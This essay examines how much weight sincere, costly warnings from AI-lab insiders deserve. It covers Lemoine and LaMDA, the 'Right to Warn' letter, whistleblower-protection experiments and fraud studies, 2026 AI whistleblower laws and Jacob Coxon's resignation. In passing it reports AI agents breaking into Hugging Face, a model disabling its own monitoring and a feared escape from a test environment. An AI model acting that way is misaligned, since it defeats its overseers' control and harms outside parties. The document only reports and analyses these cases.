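Blake Lemoine was almost certainly sincere. Hardly anyone would give up a job at Google to promote a claim they thought false, particularly after a vice president had laughed at them for it. The Washington Examiner's *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient* quoted a Google spokesperson's complaint that he "still chose to persistently violate" company policies after months of discussion. If that is right, he had plenty of warning that he might lose his job for publishing. He gained worldwide attention, but in his last blog post on the subject before he was fired, he addressed LaMDA and told it he missed it, which a publicity seeker would be unlikely to write.

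Google called Lemoine's claim "wholly unfounded," but a company has obvious reasons to say that about its own product. The outside critics are more persuasive. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quotes Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher whom Google had also fired and who had no reason to favor the company. She wrote that systems like LaMDA do not develop intent and only model how people express it in text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Lemoine's assertions "nonsense on stilts."

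In terms of likelihood ratios, their objection is that the ratio for a sentence from LaMDA about loneliness is close to 1. Google had trained LaMDA on vast amounts of human writing, in which people constantly describe their feelings, so it would produce such sentences whether or not it was ever lonely. The program's answers also changed with the conversation. In an exchange the Washington Examiner repeats from the Washington Post, LaMDA was asked whether it thought of itself as a person and replied that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent."

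Lemoine had less private evidence than his job title suggested. He told NPR that he had never had access to the parts of the system that would show what it was doing when it said it was meditating. He also held that laboratory work could not settle whether it was sentient. In a post quoted in Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022), he wrote that there was no scientific evidence either way because sentience has no accepted scientific definition, and that people fall back on "personal, spiritual and/or religious beliefs." Lemoine describes himself as a Christian mystic priest. He could have formed a belief on those grounds just as easily about a chatbot with no inner life. In terms of the worked example, the 0.8 and the 0.3 were nearly equal, so no sacrifice could help show that his claim was true.

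He showed the public most of his evidence, so outsiders could judge it directly, and losing his job added almost nothing to the case for his claim. Anyone who found the transcript unconvincing had no reason to reconsider on learning that he had been fired.

Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed to be alive. If 1 person in 200 (an invented rate) would become convinced that any fluent chatbot was sentient, there would be an 87% chance of finding at least one such person among 400 testers. Lemoine's belief can therefore be explained without assuming that LaMDA was sentient, though some of the others may have agreed with him and kept quiet after seeing how Google treated him.

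Lemoine's case shows that a costly and sincere claim can rest on very little evidence, but it doesn't show how often that happens. People remember him because his claim was so strange, and no one has recorded every costly warning by a technology employee and how it turned out. Laboratory experiments can measure how often people make false reports, but AI companies are a very different setting. Lemoine's claim is also hard to check because neither he nor his critics had an accepted test for sentience. A warning that a model can break into banks would be much easier to check.

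### Whether the people who pay most are the most mistaken

When speaking out requires a large sacrifice, that changes which believers the public hears from. The people who give up the most for a belief tend to be the most certain of it, but they are not necessarily the best informed. Similarly, when companies bid for an oil field worth about the same to all of them, the winner is often the one that most overestimated how much oil it holds.

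Imagine 1,000 employees who read the same ambiguous test results. On average they put the chance of disaster at 10%, but their estimates vary widely, and only those above 60% are willing to resign. The public then hears from the few people whose estimates are far above the staff average. If resigning required a larger sacrifice, so that only people above 90% would do it, the public would hear from those with the most extreme estimates, and their larger sacrifice would make them look more credible.

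Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, adds a reason to think that errors at labs may lean in one direction. In September 2026 he wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch. He said that people at the labs "operate with a religious energy" and that living among colleagues who treat this as normal will distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. He does not accuse them of bad faith, and he describes Coxon as genuine and well-meaning. He says a substantial group of frontier lab employees share similar views.

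A culture of this kind weakens belief as evidence because it raises the number of believers whether or not the claim is true. If 90% of insiders believed the claim when it was true and 60% when it was false, the maximum likelihood ratio would drop from 2.7 to 1.5. Even a sacrifice that fully proved an insider's sincerity would then raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 10% to only 14%. Hiring can have the same effect before anyone sees a test result, since a lab known for worrying about catastrophe attracts people who already worry about it.

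Lambert's evidence is mostly his own conversations and the impressions of friends who do not work at OpenAI or Anthropic. Those friends have a culture of their own. He also makes plain that he has a stake in the argument, since he supports open models and expects severe restrictions on them if someone uses one for a serious attack. His observation is closer to testimony than to measurement, but it is useful because few outsiders talk to so many lab employees.

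Lab culture can also push people toward complacency. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggested that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will influence their judgment, and overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. An employee whose wealth is in the company's shares would find it convenient to believe that the company is careful. Suppose complacency left employees with a 50% chance of believing in a danger if it was real and a 10% chance if it was not. A warning backed by a sacrifice could then multiply a listener's odds by at most 5, which would raise a 10% belief in the danger to about 36%. A warning therefore deserves more weight when it goes against what most of the speaker's colleagues think, and a listener should find out which kind of workplace the speaker came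 from before discounting the warning because of culture.

The main reply to the selection argument is that insiders may be more certain because they know more. An engineer who has watched a model disable its own monitoring has good reason to be surer than an outsider who has only read that this could happen. Lambert concedes part of this, writing that many of the researchers most worried about AI were among the first to bet on its progress and have been "right again and again," forecasting its capabilities better than he could have. The optimistic OpenAI staff of early 2025 were also right that progress would be rapid.

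Both sides can be right about some believers. The ceiling of 2.7 assumed that every believer was equally likely to resign, whatever the reason for the belief. Suppose that if the claim is true, 40% of the staff believe it because they have seen direct evidence and another 40% because their colleagues do. If it is false, 2% believe it because they misread a test and 28% because their colleagues do. The totals are the same 80% and 30% as before. For simplicity, assume that non-believers never resign.

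| Who is readier to resign | Share of those with direct evidence who resign | Share of other believers who resign | Likelihood ratio | Chance the claim is true, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with direct evidence | 20% | 5% | 5.6 | 38% |
| No difference | 10% | 10% | 2.7 | 23% |
| People convinced by colleagues | 5% | 20% | 1.8 | 16% |

A sacrifice can be stronger evidence than the original ceiling allows if it filters out people with poor reasons as well as people who don't believe the claim. It is weaker than the ceiling if zeal makes people willing to give up their careers while direct evidence makes them cautious, perhaps because explaining themselves would break a confidentiality agreement. Nobody has measured which pattern holds at AI labs. For an individual speaker, the best clue is often when the belief began. Someone who joined already convinced that AI would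 probably cause a catastrophe, and still thinks so on leaving, tells outsiders little about what is inside the lab, and considerably less than someone who joined unworried and changed her mind after a particular set of tests.

An insider's advantage also varies with the subject. Employees know things about current models and their employer's precautions that outsiders do not. Their advantage is much smaller on whether AI will kill everyone within 20 years, which depends on systems nobody has built and on what governments do. Lambert's disagreement with the labs is mostly about the future. Many insiders expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, to make progress explosive. Lambert expects much smaller returns, because organizations have human bottlenecks and the models remain weak at some kinds of reasoning. A good record of predicting how quickly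 models would improve is some evidence that insiders are right about self-improvement too. It is weaker evidence that they are right about catastrophe, which would also require safeguards to fail.

Employees can be late to find out even about internal matters. Lambert notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, misbehavior had built up over months and the company did not know about some of the hacks for weeks. An OpenAI employee who sincerely said during those weeks that nothing was wrong would have been mistaken despite having privileged access.

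### One cost, many claims: the "Right to Warn" letter

Speakers seldom make only one claim. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from June 2024, contains at least half a dozen. The signatories wrote that AI's risks range from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They also wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' limits and how adequate their safeguards are, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Confidentiality agreements, they added, kept them from voicing their concerns publicly.

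They asked the companies to commit to four principles. First, the companies would not make agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for it. Second, they would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. Third, they would support a culture that allows open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected. Fourth, they would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

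Signing the letter was risky for those who did it by name, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, had earlier been willing to give up most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticize OpenAI. A person's willingness to accept such a risk or loss supports each claim in the letter only as far as that person was in a position to know it was true.

*Who's the Expert?* (2022), a paper in formal logic, models sources that are never dishonest and make false reports only when they overstep their expertise. Each source has situations it cannot tell apart. A doctor, for example, may be able to distinguish a patient with one disease from a healthy patient, but not from a patient with another disease. The model also includes a completely reliable source, such as a laboratory test, whose results reveal over time which subjects each of the other sources can be trusted on. A source can be an expert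 on one claim and useless on another, so trust in it has to be judged separately for each subject.

The letter's claims come out very differently on this view:

| Claim in the letter | How well placed the signatories were to know | What their risk adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements stop employees from speaking publicly | Very well; they were bound by such agreements | A good deal, though documents are better evidence |
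| Companies hold important information about risk that the public lacks | Well, for the companies where they had worked | A good deal |
| The four principles would make AI development safer | Somewhat better than informed outsiders | A little |
| Loss of control could lead to human extinction | Not much better than outside researchers | Very little |

The signatories seem to have understood this about the last claim. They cited statements by AI companies, governments and other experts rather than asking readers to take it on their authority. Three well-known AI researchers outside the companies, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also endorsed the letter. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said that his reason for signing was not anything he currently wanted to warn about at his present or former employer, so his signature was not a report of danger at Google.

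In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the journalist Casey Newton wrote that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations from the letter's signatories would probably be disappointed. He argued that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general worries to their companies' products and decisions. He predicted that the letter would work as a Rorschach test, in which believers in existential risk would find confirmation and skeptics would find more proof that the worriers have no evidence. If both groups could read it that way, the letter's likelihood ratio for the danger itself must have been close to 1.

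Newton also gave the obvious reason for the missing details, that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. How much the omission counts against them depends on how tightly those agreements bound them. As an invented example, if contracts led insiders with serious evidence to withhold all of it 90% of the time, and insiders with nothing to reveal always revealed nothing, a letter without details should move a listener who thought it 50% likely that the signatories had such evidence down only to 47%. If there were no contracts and insiders with evidence withheld it only 30% of the time, the same letter should move the listener down to 23%. Former OpenAI employees still had confidentiality obligations in June 2024, so the 90% rate was probably closer to the truth. The excuse would be weaker for an insider who could describe a problem without revealing a secret but still kept to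 generalities.

Newton found one specific complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo told the paper that, in the view of some of his colleagues at OpenAI, Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before testing it properly. The company, which had better access to the facts, denied it. On the evidence available that day, Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity could not show whether the claim was true, because he was relaying what his colleagues believed and could have done so honestly even if they were wrong.

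His colleagues were right about at least part of it. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India. The investigation found that the test had bypassed a safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up together to review systems before release. It quoted Jacob Hilton, who also signed the letter, as saying that the breach was "kind of completely ignored." *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes a test in India without the safety board's approval. The two accounts may share sources among OpenAI's former board members, so the second provides less confirmation than a fully independent report would.

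Reporters could pursue this complaint because it named a company, a product and a missing safety check. The complaint was confirmed, which is a reason to take Kokotajlo and Hilton more seriously the next time they describe how a lab handled a safety review. It lends little support to their views on extinction, because being right about one specific case is weak evidence that someone can forecast a global catastrophe.

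## What happens to accuracy when speaking out becomes safer or better paid

Daniel Kokotajlo was free to complain to a newspaper about the Bing test, but colleagues who knew as much as he did may have signed OpenAI's exit papers and kept quiet. Lawmakers who protect or reward insiders hope to hear from colleagues like these. But the penalties that keep honest employees quiet also deter people who have nothing to report, so reducing those penalties is likely to bring more false reports as well as more true ones.

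Suppose, using invented figures, that when employees can be fired for reporting a danger, 5% of those with sound evidence report it, and so do 1% of those without. Job protection raises these rates to 40% and 20%. If three employees have sound evidence of a real danger and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it rises from 14% to 78%. But each report becomes weaker evidence, because employees with sound evidence are now only twice as likely to report as those without it, down from five times. Whether the protection is worthwhile overall depends on the real rates and on how easily someone can check the reports.

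### An experiment on protecting whistleblowers

Outside a laboratory, nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden or be sure which accusations are false. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) avoided this problem by having 600 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, play a game about misconduct at work. Each person played under one of six sets of rules, with 120 people in each of the two main sets. A session had 30 rounds, and in each round the computer formed new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions.

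The employer first learned whether the employee was productive or unproductive (each was equally likely), then chose whether to break a rule. Breaking it earned the employer 50 points and took 50 to 70 from the third party. The employee had to say whether they would report the employer if the employer had broken the rule, and whether they would if the employer had not, so the researchers could observe false reports as well as true ones. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to pay for an investigation that would reveal the truth. At the end of the round, the employer could fire the employee.

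Employees earned nothing for reporting. In the first main condition, they had no protection. Employers fired nearly all the unproductive employees, whether or not they had reported, since a replacement would produce more. They fired 30% of the productive employees who reported them and only 1% of those who kept quiet. In the second main condition, an employer could not fire anyone who had filed a report, true or false. Mechtenberg and colleagues meant this rule to resemble laws that protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they report.

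The table shows how often employees reported in these two conditions and in a third condition, which had 96 participants and protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct.

| Protection | Employee | Reported when there was misconduct | Reported when there was none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Productive | 64% | 14% | 4.6 |
| None | Unproductive | 76% | 23% | 3.3 |
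| For any report | Productive | 89% | 38% | 2.3 |
| For any report | Unproductive | 97% | 81% | 1.2 |
| For verified reports only | Productive | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| For verified reports only | Unproductive | 92% | 19% | 4.8 |

Protecting every report increased true reports, but false reports rose by more. Without protection, productive employees reported misconduct 64% of the time when it had occurred and 14% of the time when it had not, so a report from one of them should have raised a prosecutor's belief in misconduct from 50% to 82%. With protection, those rates rose to 89% and 38%, and the same report should have raised the belief to only 70%. A report from an unproductive employee became almost useless as evidence, because these employees could now keep their jobs by filing one.

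Prosecutors could not see which kind of employee had reported. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, compared with 58% when any report was protected. The 58% somewhat overstates how accurate protected reports were, because employers happened to break the rule more often in that condition. If they had broken it 40% of the time in both conditions, only about half of the protected reports would have been true.

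The drop from 71% to 58% mattered because of how the game paid prosecutors. Compared with doing nothing, a prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one, so investigating was worthwhile only if the chance of misconduct was above two-thirds. Protection pushed the chance below that threshold, and the share of reports that prosecutors investigated fell from 93% to 65%. Many of those who still investigated were probably thinking of the third party, since participants who gave away more money in a separate sharing game were more likely to follow up a protected report.

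Combining the average rates suggests that, without protection, a guilty employer had roughly a 71% chance of being investigated and an innocent one roughly a 33% chance. When any report earned protection, the chances were roughly 62% and 46%. More employees told the truth about misconduct, but prosecutors caught less of it and investigated more innocent employers. Misconduct did not fall, although the researchers' theory had predicted that it would.

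Protection made silence more informative, as it would at an AI lab. If a productive employee said nothing, a prosecutor who initially saw a 50% chance of wrongdoing should have lowered that estimate to about 30% without protection and to 15% with it.

Some of the false reports probably came from caution rather than malice. Under the rule that protected any report, 44 participants at some point played a productive employee with an honest employer. Sixteen of them never filed a false report, and ten always did. Those ten were more risk-averse on average and seem to have filed the reports to protect themselves from being fired, though productive employees who kept quiet hardly ever were.

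### Why protecting only verified reports did better

When protection depended on an investigation confirming the misconduct, truthful employees could still expect to keep their jobs, and a false report gained an employee nothing. True reports stayed about as common as when any report earned protection, while false ones nearly disappeared among productive employees. The ratio of true to false reporting rates, 16, is imprecise, since it would be 10 if the false reporting rate were 8% instead of 5%, but the improvement is large either way. Employers with unproductive staff broke the rule 20% of the time, compared with 39% under the looser protection.

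Mechtenberg and colleagues also tried protecting employees whose reports led to an investigation, whatever the investigation found. This made no significant difference to the number of false reports. Making the benefit depend on the report being true did reduce them.

Even under the stricter rule, prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports. Yet the average rates imply that about three-quarters of those reports were true, slightly more than without any protection. Prosecutors seem to have become suspicious of reports because protection existed, and to have discounted them too much. Outsiders could make the same mistake with AI insiders by dismissing a warning simply because a law protects the person who gave it.

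Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the stricter rule as policy. Real whistleblowers can wait years for a court to confirm what they said, with no protection in the meantime, and investigators sometimes miss misconduct. When the researchers set investigations to miss 30% of misconduct, employers committed it significantly more often.

The rule would be even less suitable for warnings about AI. Employees in the experiment knew for certain whether their employer had committed a violation, so every false report was a lie. An engineer at an AI lab may have only an ambiguous test result. If she thinks a model is 60% likely to be seriously dangerous, and will lose her job if an investigation doesn't confirm the danger, she may well say nothing, even though any regulator would want to hear her warning. If she is warning about what a future model will do, no investigation can confirm it in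 time to protect her.

A report in the experiment was also just a yes or no, whereas a real complaint can include documents that an investigator can check before spending much money. The stakes were small, since participants earned an average of 21 euros and nobody lost friends or a career. For AI labs, the results for productive employees are probably the better guide, because the labs compete for staff and seldom want to replace a good researcher. An employee who expects a bad performance review is more like the unproductive group and has a similar reason to file a complaint before the review arrives.

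### What happened to people who exposed corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied the 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 17% of them, more than auditors, the media or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

In 82% of cases, the employee who spoke out was fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed, according to a passage that ProMarket quotes. Many said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town, to escape harassment. Dyck and colleagues remarked that it was surprising that any of them talked.

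These cases cannot show how accurate whistleblowers are in general. The sample contains only frauds that were exposed, so it leaves out employees who accused an honest company and employees who accurately reported a fraud that was never exposed. The second group may have fared even worse.

A later study, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, followed a larger sample of people who had reported fraud against the US government. It found substantial financial costs for rank-and-file employees but little cost for middle and upper managers. If AI labs are similar, a junior engineer's complaint is stronger evidence of conviction than the same complaint from a vice president. The pattern could differ at labs, where senior people hold far more equity.

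Laws against retaliation prevent only some of the harm that comes from speaking out. Bigus and Momsen's *Whistleblowing*, a review of the law and research in Europe and the United States, describes a Korean study in which support from the government or nonprofits did not reduce how often whistleblowers were bullied. It also cites a study in which 85% of whistleblowers had severe anxiety, depression, distrust of other people or trouble sleeping. A law can give whistleblowers their jobs back, but their colleagues may still shun them. Because some of the harm remains, legal protection would probably attract fewer bluffers than the complete protection in the Hamburg experiment did.

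Lowering the financial cost of speaking out seems to bring out more complaints. Bigus and Momsen report that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with regulators after large increases in unemployment insurance, which made losing a job less painful. They also cite a finding that employees were less likely to report misconduct to outsiders at companies that had granted rank-and-file staff more unvested stock options. Those employees may have kept quiet to protect their options, but companies that share their success widely may also behave better. Grants at AI labs are much larger than at most companies, so the effect may be stronger there.

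### What rewards do to the number and quality of reports

The United States also pays some whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with a whistleblower's help, and in 2023 it gave one person $279 million.

Critics worry that such sums attract false accusations. The False Claims Act pays only for exposing fraud against the government, so Dyck, Morse and Zingales could examine this by comparing those cases with other frauds. The 2007 version of their paper concludes that the rewards helped detect fraud without increasing the number of frivolous suits. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes later research by Heemin Lee, who compared companies covered by state versions of the act with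 companies that weren't and found that such laws can help deter fraud.

This seems to conflict with the Hamburg experiment, in which a benefit for reporting made reports much less accurate. The results probably differ because these rewards are paid only if the case succeeds. Suppose reporting costs an employee $300,000 in lost earnings and legal trouble, and a successful case pays $1 million (the figures are invented). An employee with real evidence and a 60% chance of success expects to gain $300,000. A bluffer with a 5% chance expects to lose $250,000. Job protection for any report gives both of them the same benefit as soon as they file.

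A reward can also be too large. If a successful case paid $10 million, the bluffer's 5% chance would be worth $500,000, and filing would become profitable for both. Bigus and Momsen describe a model by the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati in which the best reward rises with what the whistleblower stands to lose, then drops to zero when covering that loss would take a sum that attracts too many false reports. Rewards may therefore work poorly at AI labs, where employees may risk millions.

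A study cited by Bigus and Momsen found that investigators substantiated only 237 (31%) of 770 reports made to outsiders about financial misconduct at listed American companies between 2004 and 2014. But an unsubstantiated report may still be true, and the 31% figure doesn't separate reports made with the prospect of a reward from those made without it. The figure is therefore poor evidence that paying people makes them lie, though it is a reason to investigate a report before believing it.

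The reward for whistleblowing is often modest. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* estimates that a whistleblower under the False Claims Act can expect about $140,000. That would matter to most employees, but it is about 0.3% of what the average Anthropic employee held when the company went public. An SEC award could be large enough to matter. If an employee showed that a lab had misled investors about a danger, and the lab paid a $100 million penalty, the award would be $10 million to $30 million.

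Most warnings about AI would not qualify for a reward paid as a share of penalties, because penalties require somebody to have broken a law. Such a reward can also encourage insiders to delay, since penalties tend to grow with the damage. An insider who knew a model was dangerous might wait until it had hurt someone. It would be better to reward AI insiders for reporting facts that an investigator could confirm early, such as a lab having skipped a safety test it claimed to have run.

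### Why an investigator should not respond too predictably

Regulators can also make reporting safer by hiding who reported. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyzes a manager who may be corrupt, an employee who sees what the manager does, and an investigator who relies on the employee's reports. The manager never learns whether the employee complained, but sees whether an investigation begins and can threaten in advance to punish the employee if one does.

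Suppose the investigator looks into 90% of the managers whom employees accuse and only 2% of the rest. (These figures are also invented.) The manager threatens to ruin the employee's career after any investigation, so the employee doesn't report the corruption. Investigations then almost never happen, and the manager almost never has to carry out the threat.

Now suppose the investigator looks into 60% of accused managers and 20% of the others. Staying silent no longer protects the employee much, because an investigation may come anyway. The manager would also have to carry out the threat ten times as often against employees who had said nothing. If punishing a skilled employee hurts the manager enough, the manager will give up the threat, and employees can then report what they see.

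Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an investigator who wants honest reports has to investigate some people nobody has accused, and may do well not to investigate some accusations. This wastes effort in individual cases but keeps information coming in. They suggest first giving employees enough cover that they start to complain, then investigating both accused and unaccused people more often while keeping the ratio between the two rates the same. For instance, an investigator could go from investigating 30% of accused people and 10% of unaccused people to 60% and 20%.

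Keeping the ratio constant also helps the investigator interpret complaints. If nobody complains, either the managers are honest or the employees are afraid. In the model, employees' willingness to complain about a given level of corruption depends on the ratio, not on the overall frequency of investigations, so if complaints fall after the investigator doubles both rates, the reason is less corruption rather than more fear.

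Several of the model's assumptions fit AI labs well. Only a handful of people may have seen a particular test result, so a manager can often guess who talked. Some researchers are hard to replace, so a lab that punishes one risks a serious loss. Outside evaluators who inspect every lab on a regular schedule and talk to many employees each time would give all of them some cover, while an evaluator who arrives only after a tip would expose the person who gave it. OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher who was METR's technical contact gives other employees a particular reason to want that cover, whatever the grounds for the dismissal were.

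The model is of little use for public warnings, because an insider who resigns and signs an essay has no anonymity to protect, and the public has no power to order an investigation. The model also assumes that the employee knows whether the manager is corrupt. That assumption fits a skipped safety test better than a judgment that an AI model might one day escape control.

### When several people could speak

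People usually find an accusation more convincing when several others make it too. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, show how this can fail when the accused anticipates it. In their model, a powerful person can commit an offense against each of several people, and each of them knows only about their own case. A judge convicts if the reports make it likely enough that the powerful person committed at least one offense. Anyone whose accusation doesn't lead to a conviction suffers retaliation.

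When there are two potential accusers and a judge requires two reports, an offender facing severe punishment harms at most one of them, to avoid creating two victims who could support each other. The victim can infer that the other person probably has nothing to report, which makes speaking up seem hopeless. Someone with a grudge who has not been harmed can infer that the offender probably harmed the other person, so a false report will find support. Both effects make reports less informative.

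Suppose, using invented numbers, that a victim values a conviction at 2 and would lose 3 through retaliation if her report failed. She will report only if she thinks the other person is more than 60% likely to do so too. If both of them had seen the same offense, she might put that chance at 80% and report, but if the offender had been careful to harm only her, she might put it at 20% and stay quiet.

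As the punishment becomes very severe, reports in the model become almost uninformative and offenses become common. With only one potential accuser, however, the report becomes highly informative and offenses nearly disappear. Pei and Strulovici consider several remedies, including judging each alleged offense on its own evidence, reducing the punishment so that one report can sometimes be enough, and paying a person who accuses alone. Each has drawbacks; payments, for example, cost money and invite collusion.

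The central assumption does not fit the most important warnings about AI. When a lab's model behaves alarmingly in a test, the whole team can usually see the result, so an employee who has seen it can expect that others have too. A lab also can't make a model dangerous to only one witness. More potential witnesses should therefore make the truth easier to establish, unless they all wait for someone else to speak.

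The assumption fits better when a company deals with employees one at a time, as when it pressures them over exit papers or punishes them for raising concerns. An executive who wanted to silence critics would be wise to do it rarely and give a different reason each time. Each critic would then look like an isolated case and might doubt that anyone else had a similar story. So outsiders should not dismiss such a complaint just because only one person has made it. The labs currently face fairly mild legal penalties for retaliation, so the model's extreme results are unlikely to apply.

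Open letters address part of the problem by making it safer to speak without paying anyone to lie. Organizers can collect signatures privately and publish only once they have enough, so that no signer is exposed alone. However, the signatures are then no longer independent of one another.

### What the law protects in late 2026

Older whistleblower laws leave a gap for AI insiders, because most of them protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers insiders worry about break no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses OpenAI's July incident as an example. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and warned a government agency.

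California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrows the gap slightly. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a breach of the law itself, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have met that threshold. The employee doesn't need proof, only reasonable cause to believe the report, and can take it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company.

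SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The restriction may make reports more accurate on average, because safety staff are more likely than other employees to have direct evidence. But it leaves out an engineer on another team who comes across something alarming, and she may be the only person outside the safety team's chain of command who knows about it.

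Congress could also weaken California's SB 53. A House draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. How much of SB 53's whistleblower protection survived would depend on the final wording.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, is broader. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, as well as those reporting violations of law. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. OnLabor's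 *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also favors the federal bill over California's law because the bill covers more workers and kinds of disclosure.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court after 180 days, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators whom labs hire to test their models, though they are among the people best placed to notice a problem.

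In June 2026, LegisLetter reported that the bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had still not settled the defense bill in early October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the committees responsible for it.

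The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, including breaches that are very likely but haven't happened yet. They must believe in good faith that the misconduct is real, but they don't have to prove it, and their motives are irrelevant. The EU's AI Act is scheduled to extend this protection to people who report breaches of that act from August 2026. An employee in Europe who thinks a model is dangerous therefore has the clearest protection if the company has also failed in a duty under the act, such as the duty of the largest developers to assess and reduce serious risks.

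| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Not passed as of early October | In force; AI Act breaches scheduled for inclusion from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Staff who handle serious safety risks | AI employees; contractors too in the defense bill version | Employees, contractors and others connected through work |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Substantial and specific dangers, and violations of law | Breaches of listed EU laws |
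| Standard | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Good-faith belief |
| Reward for a true report | None | None | None |

All three protect a report before anyone has verified it, so they are closer to the looser rule in the Hamburg experiment. This is probably the right choice for dangers that no court can confirm in time, but the officials who receive the reports will need staff who can check them. Without enough staff, they may investigate a smaller share of reports, as the prosecutors did.

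Employees may still struggle to show that a company punished them for speaking. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The EU directive makes such cases easier for the employee by presuming that harmful treatment after a protected report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. That helps honest whistleblowers, but it also makes a weak report more useful to someone who expects to be fired anyway.

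The laws also give much less protection to people who speak publicly. California's law and the federal bill cover reports to officials and within the company, and the EU directive protects public disclosure only in limited cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. An AI employee who posts a warning on social media still takes most of the risk they would have taken in 2024, so outsiders have little reason to discount the warning because of these laws.

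## A full assessment of one warning, Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon took the risk of announcing publicly on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had studied mathematics and worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, among other projects, according to Gizmodo. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, and after resigning he said he was leaving the industry, CTV News reported.

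*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces all seven of Coxon's posts. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that improves itself. He said the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade," and that executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press. In his account, many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but felt they must get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities.

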